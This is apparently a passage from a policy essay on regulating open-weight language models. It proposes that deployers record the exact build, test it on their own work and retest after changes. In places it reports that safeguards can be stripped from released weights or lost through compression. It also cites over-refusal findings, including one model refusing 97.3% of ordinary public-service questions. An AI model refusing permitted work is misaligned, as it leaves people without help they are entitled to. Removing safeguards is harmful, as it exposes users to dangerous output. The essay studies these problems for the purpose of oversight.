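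An essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that developers build language models from human expression and to produce more of it, so the models themselves have a claim to be "pure speech". If courts agreed, the government would have to show that a restriction served a compelling purpose and went no further than necessary. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position between the two. It argues that a chatbot's output is not a message from one person to another, since the developer may disagree with what it says, but accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional.

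Rozenshtein's distinction is convincing when a company ships a model as part of a product. It is less convincing when a researcher publishes weights so that others can study how the model works, even though they study it with software rather than by reading the numbers. Courts may therefore protect some releases more than others.

Vagle suggests building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whether or not courts decide weights are speech. A careful legislator would start with the safeguards the judges in *Bernstein* found missing.

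A ban on Chinese models could also conflict with Americans' right to receive foreign publications, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1965. In January 2025, however, the court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. National security can therefore justify a restriction, especially one that targets foreign control of a product more than the ideas in it.

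### Can safeguards survive release?

Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and the House chairmen estimate that doing so for Zhipu's latest model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. Restrictions would be less necessary if developers could build in lasting safeguards. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) look for a policy between fully open and fully closed models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, they argue that better technical safeguards, new standards and a better-prepared society could together make open models safer.

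Researchers have tried training models to resist later changes to their weights. These defences often worked in their inventors' tests but failed when other researchers varied the attack. A more promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such text, and their other abilities did not suffer. They could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, and an attacker with more data might have succeeded.

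Filtering the training data suits small models, because a developer can afford to train one from scratch. But it only works for knowledge that honest users don't need. For example, removing all text about tenancy law would keep a model from writing dangerous instructions on the subject, but would also keep it from writing a lawful eviction notice.

### What the size evidence changes

American policy on open weights has generally assumed that small models need little attention. NTIA's remit began at tens of billions of parameters, and the control on closed weights began at 10^26 training operations. The law-of-war test weakens that assumption, because the small Qwen model broke far more legal limits than its much larger relative. A small model may be a bad choice for giving legal advice even if it could never design a cyberattack.

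But these were good-faith failures, and a ban on publishing small models could prevent them only by removing the product. Whether that helped would depend on what people used instead. Suppose a small model puts an unlawful term in 30 of every 100 tenancy letters, a hosted model in 10, and a landlord writing alone in 20. If every landlord switched to the hosted model, the ban would prevent 20 bad letters per 100. If they all wrote their own, it would prevent 10. If they all used an older model they had already downloaded, which gets 40 wrong, the ban would add 10.

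Stopping new releases could well leave people with the least reliable models, especially those who have no internet connection or cannot send their data to a hosted service. A ban cannot recall existing copies, and in the hospital-robot test newer models generally broke fewer rules than older ones of the same size. There were many exceptions, so replacing an old model with a new one would not always help.

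Export controls fit good-faith failure even less well. They restrict foreigners' access to a model but leave Americans free to use it, even though a discriminatory job advertisement does as much harm in the United States as abroad. MacCarthy's proposed mandatory review could do more if it covered everyday tasks as well as cyberattacks and pathogens, and compressed versions of the model as well as the original.

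## What would a rule on the deployed configuration require?

A configuration rule would require anyone who deploys a model to record exactly what is running, test it on the work it will do, repeat the test after important changes and report serious failures. The rule would apply to models of any size, so a small model doing a job it handles well could pass while a much larger one failed. Researchers have proposed most of these requirements separately, and EU law contains some of them. But the EU's main duties don't start until December 2027 and will not cover most everyday uses.

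### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it is usually impossible to tell whether a model is safe without knowing how people will use it. Their main example is a phishing email, which may warn an employee about a deadline and ask them to open a link. The same text could appear in an ordinary work email, and the danger lies in the linked page, which the model has no access to. The only sure way to stop a model from writing phishing emails would be to stop it from writing any emails. They therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as the scanners that already block dangerous links.

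They accept a few exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Open weights strengthen his point, because a user can delete a filter but cannot easily restore dangerous knowledge that a developer kept out of the training data. *Position* (2026), a paper on limiting what models can do, recommends combining controls on the training data, the weights and the surrounding system, because each has weaknesses.

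This dispute is mostly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside harm to people who rely on flawed legal or medical advice, and say that studying models makes sense in those cases, so their essay only weakly supports a rule aimed at failures in good-faith use. Ordinary safety engineering is a better precedent. Engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, so they judge a self-driving car against the roads, speed limits and weather it will meet (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025, *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*).

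*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a study of AI agents in small firms, found that the choice of model mattered far less than how a firm configured the agent. A good result in a developer's tests is a poor guide to what a busy owner will get, because the tests describe each task precisely and the owner may describe the job in one sentence. But the model can also matter a great deal, as the gap between the two Qwen models in the law-of-war test showed. A configuration rule can cover both cases because the model is part of the configuration.

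### Recording what is running

Suppose a clinic runs a 4-billion-parameter open model, compressed to 4 bits, on the computer at its reception desk. The assistant sorts emails from patients and drafts replies. The clinic's record might look like this:

| Part of the configuration | The clinic's record |
|---|---|
| Build | File hash, model name, precision and the tool that made the file |
| Runtime | Name and version of the program that runs the model, and its loading settings |
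| Prompts | The full standing instructions, the conversation template and how randomly the model picks words |
| Filters | A program that blocks any draft containing another patient's name |
| Tools | The assistant can read the appointment calendar but not change it |
| Permitted tasks | Sorting email and drafting replies about appointments, in English and Polish, with no advice on doses |
| Human checks | A receptionist approves every reply, and a nurse handles anything about symptoms |

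A file hash, commonly SHA-256, is a short code that a program calculates from the entire contents of a file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different code, so the clinic can confirm that it has the tested build by comparing its file's hash with that build's hash. A model's name does not identify the build, and precision labels are unreliable too. In the cases Ferrara examined, labels understated the compression by a factor of 3 to 14. He wants evaluations to name the configuration that people will use, which he considers a small demand that is easy to meet.

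The record needs to include the runtime and its settings as well as the hash, because the hash identifies only the file. The library used in the law-of-war test, for example, can load a 16-bit file and compress it in memory, so the same hash could belong to a model running at 16, 8 or 4 bits.

At least one developer already recommends most of this. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which presents an open 30-billion-parameter model for Indian languages, recommends that deployers log the model version, quantization, template and sampling settings so they can investigate incidents. It also recommends asking for confirmation before the model takes any action with serious consequences.

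The human checks are the easiest part to record badly. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often point to an organisation chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence names the reviewer and records their authority, what makes them step in, whom they call and what happened when the system went wrong. The clinic would record which nurse receives an email about chest pain and who covers when she is away.

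### Testing it on its own job

The clinic should test the assistant on requests like those its patients send and judge the replies by the rules that apply to the clinic's work. The tests might check whether the assistant reveals someone else's details in a draft, suggests a dose or fails to pass an urgent symptom to the nurse. They should also include many routine requests, to check that the assistant doesn't refuse ordinary tasks such as moving an appointment.

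Ferrara points out that a law requiring only "a safety evaluation" would let developers choose the standard short tests, which compressed models tend to pass. He wants any official evaluation to include long, open-ended answers in more than one language. The clinic would need to test its Polish replies as thoroughly as its English ones.

The format of a test can change its result considerably. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put the same questions to five leading models as multiple choice and as open questions, and measured safety changed by about 5 to 20 percentage points on the bias and flattery tests. A model that scored 90% on a bias test with answer options could score 99% without them. The two formats also used different scoring methods, so the change does not mean that the models became safer. But it is a good reason for the clinic to test with emails, since that is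 what its patients will send.

For military buyers, Li and colleagues call for procurement standards that require high legal compliance, appropriate uncertainty when information is incomplete, and models at higher precision. The uncertainty requirement would also suit a clinic, where one patient's records may contain two different allergy lists. When the testers replaced 40% of the facts in a scenario with contradictory reports, Claude Opus 4.6's plan score fell from 8.4 to 4.8 out of 10. The models tended to pick one version and ignore the conflict. Requiring higher precision is less useful than testing the actual build, and Li and colleagues don't set a pass mark for compliance.

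A single pass mark would not work for every rule. *RADE* (2026), a framework for comparing ways of deploying language models, argues that a deployment measure has to account for the consequences of errors as well as their frequency. The clinic might tolerate a stiff tone in one reply out of 20, but not a leaked diagnosis. *RADE* also measures how much work a system passes to people. If the assistant sends every email to the nurse, it will break few rules but save no time, and she may start approving emails without reading them.

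### How many tests are enough?

Suppose the assistant handles n test requests without breaking a particular rule. Its true violation rate, p, may still be above zero. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

| Tests with no violations | Highest plausible violation rate |
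|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 136 | 2.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If 136 tests, the number of scenarios in the law-of-war test, produced no failures, the clinic could therefore be reasonably confident only that the failure rate is below about 2.2%. With no failures in 300 tests, it could be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%. If the clinic receives 500 emails a week, that could still leave the receptionist up to five bad drafts to catch.

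The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the clinic writes 30 requests and rewords each one ten times, it has 300 prompts but perhaps little more information than 30 would give. At worst, a clean run would support only a rate below 9.5%. If whoever marks the replies misses one violation in five, 300 apparently clean replies support a rate below about 1.2% rather than 1.0%.

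A rule that required a perfect score would also reject many good systems. An assistant that breaks a rule once in 500 requests has only a 55% chance of passing 300 tests without a violation. The clinic could instead run 473 tests and allow one violation, which gives the same confidence that the violation rate is below 1%. The same assistant would then pass about 76% of the time. Whoever sets the test has to fix the number of tests and permitted violations in advance, or a supplier could keep adding tests until the result looked acceptable.

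At 4 bits, Qwen3.5-4B took about 20 seconds to produce each military plan on a gaming laptop. At that speed, 300 tests would take less than two hours, but marking the replies would take ten hours if a member of staff spent two minutes on each.

### When to test again

The clinic will eventually change something in its configuration. In the June audit of compressed builds, *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) rejected one build out of six even in the common Q4_K_M format. Every new file hash should therefore require a new test.

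Small changes to the prompt can matter just as much. In the hospital-robot test, a short reminder to behave responsibly made a 4-billion-parameter medical model refuse nearly every harmless order. Since the computing takes only hours, the clinic could reasonably rerun all its tests after any change to the build, runtime, prompts, filters or tools. If the clinic sets the model to give the same reply whenever it gets the same input, staff need to grade only the replies that changed. New tasks, languages or groups of patients need new test requests, because the old ones do not cover them.

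Software around the model can also change the model's input without anyone noticing. Gringras tested six leading models directly and inside three common kinds of software, scoring 60,112 answers in total. Two of the three kinds changed average safety by less than a percentage point. The third, which splits a question into parts, gives them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers, lowered the average by 7.3 points. Splitting the questions often dropped the answer options, so the copies were working on a different question.

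The averages also hid large differences between models. On a test of whether models flatter the user, the splitting software made Claude Opus 4.6 do 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 do 18.8 points better. Nobody could have predicted Llama's result from Claude's, and Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test. However, none of the six models was phone-sized, and the type of software explained far less of the overall variation than the choice of benchmark did.

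A change to another system can have the same effect. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. An update that makes the first system more accurate may make the second work less well, even though nobody has changed the second. The clinic's list of changes should therefore include changes to the systems that feed its assistant, such as new booking software that adds longer notes to each email.

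Hosted services need regular retesting even when the customer changes nothing. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that models' scores on its refusal test changed from one day to the next, which suggests that companies were altering the safeguards around them. A local model has an advantage here because its file stays the same until someone replaces it or the app updates itself.

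Comparing two builds takes more tests than people might expect. Suppose the clinic runs its old and new builds on the same 300 requests and checks a minor rule, such as replying in the patient's language. On 18 requests only the new build breaks the rule, and on 12 only the old one does, so the new build looks 2 percentage points worse. If b and c are these two shares, the approximate 95% margin of error is:

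margin = 1.96 × √((b + c − (b − c)²) ÷ n)

With b = 0.06, c = 0.04 and n = 300, the margin is 3.6 points, so the new build could be anywhere from 5.6 points worse than the old one to 1.6 points better. Because n is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many requests. With 1,200 requests and the same shares, the margin would be 1.8 points, just small enough to show that the new build is worse.

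Some violations will appear only once the model is in use. The clinic would report serious ones, attaching the configuration record and the request that caused the violation, with personal details removed. Others could then reproduce the failure, and anyone using a file with the same hash would know that it might affect them. The clinic could also add the request to its own tests.

### What prompts and filters can repair

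If the assistant fails, the clinic can try changing the configuration before it looks for another model, for example by having the model reason in writing before it answers. In the law-of-war test, this raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points across the five models that support it. The gain looks similar for large and small models in percentage points, but different as a share of each model's initial violations.

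| Model | Limits broken without reasoning | Limits broken with reasoning | Share of violations removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.0% | 5.5% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 11.5% | 8.5% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.0% | 10.9% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 21.0% | 15.5% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.5% | 57.6% | 6% |

Reasoning removed at least a quarter of the large models' violations but only about a sixteenth of the small one's. Qwen3.5-4B reached 42.4% compliance, which is still far too low for the job. Reasoning helps a model apply a rule it knows, but probably doesn't help if the model never learned the rule.

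Li and colleagues suggest a version that takes less compute, which is to instruct the model to list three critical legal limits before it recommends a plan. They did not report testing this instruction separately, and their figures come from the models' built-in reasoning modes. It may do little for Qwen3.5-4B, which missed most of the limits when it answered normally. A deployer who knows which rules apply could write them into the prompt, but would then need to test whether the model follows them.

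Ferrara's results for stereotypes are similarly mixed. Switching on reasoning roughly halved stereotyping in some model families and made no difference in others. He therefore warns against laws that require a particular fix, since it may not work on every model. A rule that specifies the result instead leaves deployers free to find a fix that works on theirs.

Filters can do more against openly harmful requests. *SAFESHIELD* (2026) presents a set of filters for small models, tested on Qwen3-4B with 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. The model blocked 69.0% of the harmful prompts on its own and 88.0% with the filters. With Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, a widely known filtering system, it blocked only 52.0%, less than with no filter at all. This comparison comes from the paper that presents the competing filters, so NeMo might do better in an independent test. Still, the result shows that a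 deployer cannot assume adding a filter will help.

*SAFESHIELD* also blocked 10.5% of the harmless prompts. If 10 emails in every 10,000 were harmful, filters with these error rates would block about nine of them, along with about 1,050 harmless emails. That might be acceptable for a service that attracts many abusive requests, but it would be a serious problem for the clinic, whose patients mostly want appointments.

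A filter of this kind also screens for harmful requests, but most good-faith failures begin with innocent ones. Simple checks designed for the clinic's own work may help more. A program that compares the names in each draft with the recipient's name could catch many leaks without interpreting the text, though it would miss a patient who is described but not named. Narrowing the permitted tasks can help even more. An assistant that only fills in approved appointment templates has few chances to write anything about doses.

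### Certifying the software around the model

Kereopa-Yorke, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *The Harness Is the Contract*, go further, arguing that regulators should certify the software around a model and treat the model as a replaceable part. They were responding to Robodebt, an automated scheme that the Australian government used between 2015 and 2019 to raise unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. They argue that better software rules would have made the scheme's legal basis visible and given people a route to a human caseworker.

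Their software, called a harness, has three parts. The first limits the reply according to how risky the question is. The second restricts the model to 951 approved government sources. The third makes the model fill in a form stating whether it refuses, which source it relies on and whether a person should review the answer. The harness is about 3,000 lines of code.

The researchers tested ten models on 146 questions about public services in South Australia, covering topics such as court procedure, mental health crises and bushfire preparation. Without the harness, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.3% of the questions and GPT-5.4-mini refused 1.4%. With the harness, the gap between the most and least cautious models shrank from 95.9 percentage points to 21.9. Giving the models access to documents without the rest of the harness left a gap of 35 to 38 points.

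The harness also made every model better at choosing what to refuse. The researchers measured this with F1, which combines the share of necessary refusals a model made with the share of its refusals that were justified. A perfect score is 1. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.72 and Opus rose from 0.20 to 0.80, but GPT-4.1-mini, a compact hosted model, scored highest at 0.87. In a separate test designed to make models invent official documents, the harness cut the rate at which they did so from 23.3% to between 3.3% and 6.7%, depending on how the judges scored the answers.

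This is encouraging evidence that good software can make an 8-billion-parameter model much more useful for public services. However, each test question came with information about its risk, which a real service would lack. In a clinic, another program or person would have to label the incoming messages and would sometimes get the labels wrong. On the 103 questions that did not trigger the risk rules, the models differed more in what they refused with the harness than without it.

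The results also suggest that the choice of model matters. Models using identical software still differed by a large margin, 21.9 points, and Gringras found that the same software could push two models in opposite directions. Regulators could reasonably certify the harness once and reuse its list of sources and its rules, which public bodies can own and inspect. They would still need to test each model inside the harness and record the hash of the one that passed.

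### What EU law already requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general configuration rule, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as tools that screen job applicants, decide on credit or form part of certain regulated products. The Act gives one set of duties to the provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it, and another to the deployer. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties, which cover some parts of a configuration rule better than others.

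| Configuration rule | What the AI Act requires for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| Record the configuration | Deployers keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if they control them |
| Stay within permitted tasks | Deployers follow the provider's instructions for use |
| Test it on its own job | Providers assess the system before sale, and deployers monitor it in use |
| Keep human checks | Deployers assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to oversee it |
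| Retest after changes | A substantial modification can require a new assessment |
| Report failures | Deployers report serious incidents immediately, and suspend a system they have reason to think poses a risk |

The deployer therefore has no general duty to test the system on its own tasks before using it. Deployers that control the input data must make sure it is relevant and representative, and employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system at work. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, according to VDE, a German technology association.

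None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) confirms that the new dates cover deployers as well as providers. Systems on the market before these dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A supplier could avoid the duties for years by selling a system just before the deadline without significantly changing its design afterwards.

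Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer can also become a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives an ordinary one a high-risk purpose. Schnurr gives the example of a company that writes a prompt to make a general chatbot rank job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it has not changed the model. A configuration rule should likewise base duties on how the system is used.

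It is harder to say which changes count as substantial. A change is likely to qualify if the original assessment did not anticipate it and it alters the system's purpose or may affect its compliance. Schnurr describes an employer that lowers the cutoff score for shortlisting applicants, using settings the supplier provided. The risk may have changed even though nobody has changed any code or data. In another case, the supplier replaces the underlying model with a newer one. Whether that counts depends partly on which changes the supplier declared in advance, which gives suppliers a reason to describe their plans broadly. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidance. A file hash would at least show that the model had changed, and a fixed set of tests would show whether the change mattered.

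The amended Article 25 also requires the original provider to share technical documentation and known failure modes with new providers and give them access for testing. The original provider can avoid this by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Companies that supply parts for high-risk systems must also agree in writing what information they will share. Most free, open-source components are exempt, but general-purpose models are not. It is unclear how a developer that posts weights for anonymous download would sign an agreement with everyone who builds on them.

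One narrower EU rule already applies to models of any size. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned the sale of systems that foreseeably produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, unless the systems have reasonable safeguards. Systems intended to produce such material are banned whatever safeguards they have. Under the regulation's preamble, safeguards include the model's own training, filters, prompt controls and limits on use, and any corrective measures should take account of how the developer released the system, including as open source.

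The clinic's assistant would probably fall outside the high-risk rules if it only handled appointments. If its maker intended it to recommend treatment, it could count as a medical device. The National Law Review lists medical devices among the products whose AI duties now start in 2028. The café owner who asks a general assistant to write a job advertisement is probably not using a high-risk system either, but a tool designed to rank the applicants would be one. Discrimination law still applies to her advertisement, but the AI Act does not require anyone to test whether the assistant follows that law.

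## Who could be made to comply, and where would such a rule fail?

A configuration rule would work best on organisations that choose a model, control how it runs and are easy for a regulator to find, such as hospitals and phone makers. A defence ministry also meets these conditions, but only its own state can make it comply. The rule would hardly affect a person who runs a downloaded model at home.

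In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a frontier AI bill. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that it applied strict standards based on model size without adequately considering whether systems would run in high-risk settings. SB 53, which he signed a year later, still relies on a compute threshold. Basing duties on how a model is used would meet his objection, but lawmakers would have to decide which of the many people who handle an open model should have to comply.

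### From the developer to the user

Suppose Alibaba publishes a small model, a hobbyist compresses it to 4 bits, and Hugging Face hosts the compressed file. A software company builds the file into an app, and a clinic installs the app. A student downloads the same file and runs it at home.

| Actor | What it knows | What it can change | Can a regulator find it? | Duty that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
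| Original developer | Training data, safety training and test results | The weights before release, and later versions | Yes, if it is a company, though it may be abroad | Publish test results and known failures |
| Maker of a compressed build | The source file, tool and settings | Precision and rounding method | Often only as an account name | State the source, tool, settings and any tests |
| Hosting site | File hash, uploader's account and number of downloads | Whether the file stays up and what its page shows | Yes | Display the build's details and warn of serious failures |
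| App or device maker | The whole product and its intended tasks | Build, prompts, filters, tools and updates | Yes | Test the product before release and after changes |
| Professional deployer | Its own work, the people affected and the rules that apply | Choice of product, permitted tasks and human checks | Usually | Test on its own work, keep the checks and report failures |
| Private user | What they want and what they do with the answer | Anything on their own device | Rarely | Obey ordinary law when using the output |

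The developer knows the most about how it trained the model, but the least about how people use it. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers open models harder to keep safe because developers lose control of them after release. This loss of control is also a good reason to place the developer's main duties before release and not to hold it responsible for everything other people later do with the model.

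Hobbyists who compress models are harder to regulate. Compressed builds need testing because compression can remove a model's refusals, but a full test takes about three hours of computing per build, and many hobbyists work unpaid under a username. A legal duty to test would probably make some stop and others hide. It makes more sense to require testing from the company that puts the build into a product, and to ask the hobbyist only for details that take a few minutes to write down.

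### How California changed its bills

Slater (2026) argues in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that duties should match what each actor knows and controls. He opposes a general duty on developers to monitor and control what other people do with their work. But he does not want open projects exempt from all regulation, and notes that they can test their software, document it and develop it securely.

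His main example is California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025, which requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age or birth date at account setup and to pass an age range to apps. Apple or Microsoft could do this easily, but many versions of the free operating system Linux come from volunteers and have no central user accounts. The act also appeared to make people responsible for merely contributing code to an operating system.

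After open-source groups objected, California legislators limited their age verification bill to finished consumer products. They also exempted anyone who distributes an operating system or app under a licence that lets others copy, redistribute and modify it. The exemption survived in the version both chambers passed, according to Linuxiac's *California’s Age Verification Bill Passes with Linux Exemption Intact*. The digital rights group EFF called the change a meaningful improvement, though it still opposes age checks. Slater reports that Colorado took a similar approach. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act largely excludes free software supplied outside commercial activity, and has lighter rules for organisations that look after open-source projects.

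Slater's principle is sound, but the Californian exemption doesn't fully follow it because the exemption depends on the licence. A large company could run user accounts, publish its operating system under an open licence and escape a duty it could easily meet. If a configuration rule copied this wording, a phone maker might avoid testing its assistant by releasing the code. A better test would be whether a company offers a finished product and can update it.

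Legislators also changed the state's AI Transparency Act, which requires hidden labels in AI-generated images, audio and video. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the original act required a developer that knew a licensee had removed the labelling function to revoke the licensee's contract. GitHub, Hugging Face and others objected that open-source licences are permanent, and wanted a notice in the documentation to be enough. The Software Freedom Conservancy replied that the companies seemed to be misunderstanding these licences on purpose, and pointed out that none of them had released a complete generative AI system under one.

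The amended act, SB 1000, became law on 30 September 2026. Under its text, published by CalMatters (2026), a developer that knows an identifiable licensee has broken the rules has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. After a notice, the licensee has 96 hours to report that it has fixed the system or stopped using it. If it does neither, the developer must tell the state's attorney general. The developer has no duty to monitor anyone. The amendment also removed a threshold of one million monthly users, so small developers now have the same duties as large ones.

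SB 1000 does not cover text, but a similar procedure could pass on reports that a language model had leaked patients' names. Its weakness is the word "knows", because a developer that never reads the complaints it receives may never have to act.

### A hospital that keeps its data in-house

Maor (2026) writes in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that organisations are adopting open-weight models for lower costs, privacy and control, but that many are not dealing with the risks. Hospitals are a good place to start enforcing a rule because they can lose their licences, their staff can recognise a dangerous answer, and they already have a duty to protect patients. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a 2024 federal rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by tools that support clinical decisions.

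California has now divided this work between developers and hospitals. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 503* (2026), the developer of a clinical tool with a foreseeable risk of bias must describe the tool's training data, testing and known risks, and explain how to monitor those risks. The hospital must monitor the tool regularly and take reasonable steps to reduce the bias. The law would cover a model that ranks patients' messages by urgency, but not one that only books appointments.

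An open model makes the division between developer and deployer less clear. Alibaba publishes a general model, so a hospital that turns it into a clinical tool may be both. SB 503 excuses such a hospital from writing the required documents for an internal tool only if it already has equivalent information. If Alibaba has not described the model's training data, the hospital may be unable to find out what the data included.

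Choosing a medical model would not solve the problem, since Nakao and Takemoto found no significant overall safety benefit when they compared 14 medical models with the general models they came from. The hospital needs to test its own configuration, but SB 503 does not clearly require that before use. An early version of the bill would have made developers and health facilities test for bias together, using each facility's patient population. A later version would have required yearly independent audits from 2030. Neither requirement was in the bill that passed, according to the versions collected by CalMatters. The final law also covers only bias, so a tool that gave every patient the same wrong dose would not violate it.

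### A phone maker that ships one to millions

The phone maker chooses the build, writes the prompts and sends out the updates. A regulator can buy the phone in a shop and test it. One set of tests can also protect many people. If 50 million phones each handle ten requests a week to which some legal rule applies, an assistant that breaks the rule once in 1,000 requests would break it 500,000 times a week across all the phones.

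A run of 3,000 tests with no violations supports a violation rate below about 0.1%, so the company could check for a problem on that scale. Marking the replies would take 100 hours at two minutes each. For three builds in 20 languages, marking would take 6,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for three people. That is a small cost for a product that sells in the millions.

Deciding what to test is harder. A clinic can limit its assistant to appointments, but people will ask a phone for almost anything. The company could start with common tasks that have legal consequences, such as job advertisements, tenancy letters and questions about medicines. It would also learn about fewer failures than the operator of a hosted service, because the conversations stay on the phone. A button for reporting bad answers would help, but only when users notice that an answer is bad.

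Other companies' apps may use the phone's built-in model with their own prompts. Each pairing of model and prompts is a new configuration, which the app's maker should test. The phone maker would still need to warn those companies before replacing the model, since an update could change the behaviour of every app that relies on it.

### A defence ministry that buys one for drones

A defence ministry has more power over its suppliers than any hospital has. It can write a pass mark into the contract, test the complete drone and refuse to pay if the drone fails. It also has military lawyers who can judge the results.

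Civilian regulators usually have no authority over military AI. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that joined it to check whether new weapons would break international law, but each state runs its own checks and seldom publishes them. A defence ministry could therefore decide for itself how strict the rule would be.

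A ministry that required 95% compliance in the law-of-war test could not buy any of the nine models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 with written reasoning. The small models did far worse, so the ministry would have to give them a narrower job than choosing targets, such as turning an operator's spoken orders into flight commands. That job would need its own tests. If its country is losing a war, the ministry may lower the pass mark instead. Parliaments, allies and countries that supply parts can press it not to, but they need to see the test results first.

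### A person who runs one at home

A student who runs a small model on their own computer has no licence to lose and nobody to report to. The model works offline, so no company or authority can see what it writes. Techdirt has argued that the spread of local models makes copyright harder to enforce for similar reasons. Inspecting people's computers would be a serious intrusion, and most of what inspectors found would be harmless.

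The law can still punish home users who send threats or publish a libel, whatever software wrote them. It can also improve the products they choose. Many will install a finished app rather than choose a file from a download site, and they will probably keep its default model, as foreign customers in the 1990s kept the encryption that came with their software. If the app's maker has tested that default, they benefit without having any legal duty themselves, but people who download the bare weights do not get this protection.

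A rule could require more of the café owner than of the student, but less than of the clinic. She uses the model for business, but nobody could reasonably expect her to run 300 tests before advertising for a waiter. The maker of her app should do the testing, and her duty could be limited to following the maker's instructions and reading the advertisement before she prints it.

### Small firms and weekly updates

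Testing takes about as much work for a two-doctor clinic as for a large hospital, so a uniform rule would be hardest on small organisations. If 1,000 clinics each spent ten hours marking 300 replies from the same product, the work would total 10,000 hours. If the supplier ran 270 common tests once and each clinic added 30 of its own, the total would fall to about 1,009 hours.

The drawback of this saving is that a clean run of 30 tests rules out only violation rates above about 9.5% for behavior specific to a clinic. That may be enough for the tone of a reply but not for doses. A fair rule would require more local testing where mistakes are more serious, and public bodies could pay for shared test sets. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed California's new auditing laws partly because they might add to a patchwork of standards, Xinhua reports. A shared test format would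 reduce that problem, though states could still set different pass marks.

Frequent updates are a harder problem. A clinic that updated its model every week and marked every reply would spend 520 hours a year on marking, more than a quarter of a full-time job. Marking only the replies that changed would save little time after a new build, because Kaya found that compression altered most replies. The clinic could instead update four times a year, which would take 40 hours, and install urgent security fixes separately. Software companies that insist on weekly releases should pay to test them, and should not send a clinic any change they cannot afford to test.

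### Could paperwork replace safety?

A company could keep perfect records of a system that gives bad advice, and an audit under California's new laws might not catch the problem. According to Xinhua, the laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor might therefore approve a clinic's procedures without sending its AI assistant an email. From 2029, only registered auditors may conduct covered audits. Connecticut and Virginia have similar frameworks, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

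Inspectors can guard against this by checking the build's file hash and bringing their own test requests. If an assistant breaks a rule in 10% of cases, 50 surprise requests have a 99.5% chance of exposing a violation. If the rate is 1%, the chance is only 39%. A short inspection can therefore catch frequent violations, but passing one doesn't prove that a system complies.

Human checks can also become a formality that shifts blame to whoever clicked "approve". *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes AB 2575, a bill that addresses this in healthcare. The legislature passed it in August 2026. According to CalMatters's summary, the bill would stop anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed a clinical tool from arguing that they are not liable because a health worker failed to override it. The supplier and the hospital would then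 have a reason to fix the tool instead of relying on health workers to catch its mistakes.

### Hosted models and malicious users

A rule that applied only to local models would push deployers towards hosted ones. Some deployers would make fewer mistakes as a result, but the hospital would lose the privacy it wanted, and a care worker without a connection would have no assistant. The rule should therefore cover both kinds of model. Hosted services would still have an advantage, because their owners can spread the cost of testing across paying customers, while a free model may bring in no money. This is another argument for public test sets.

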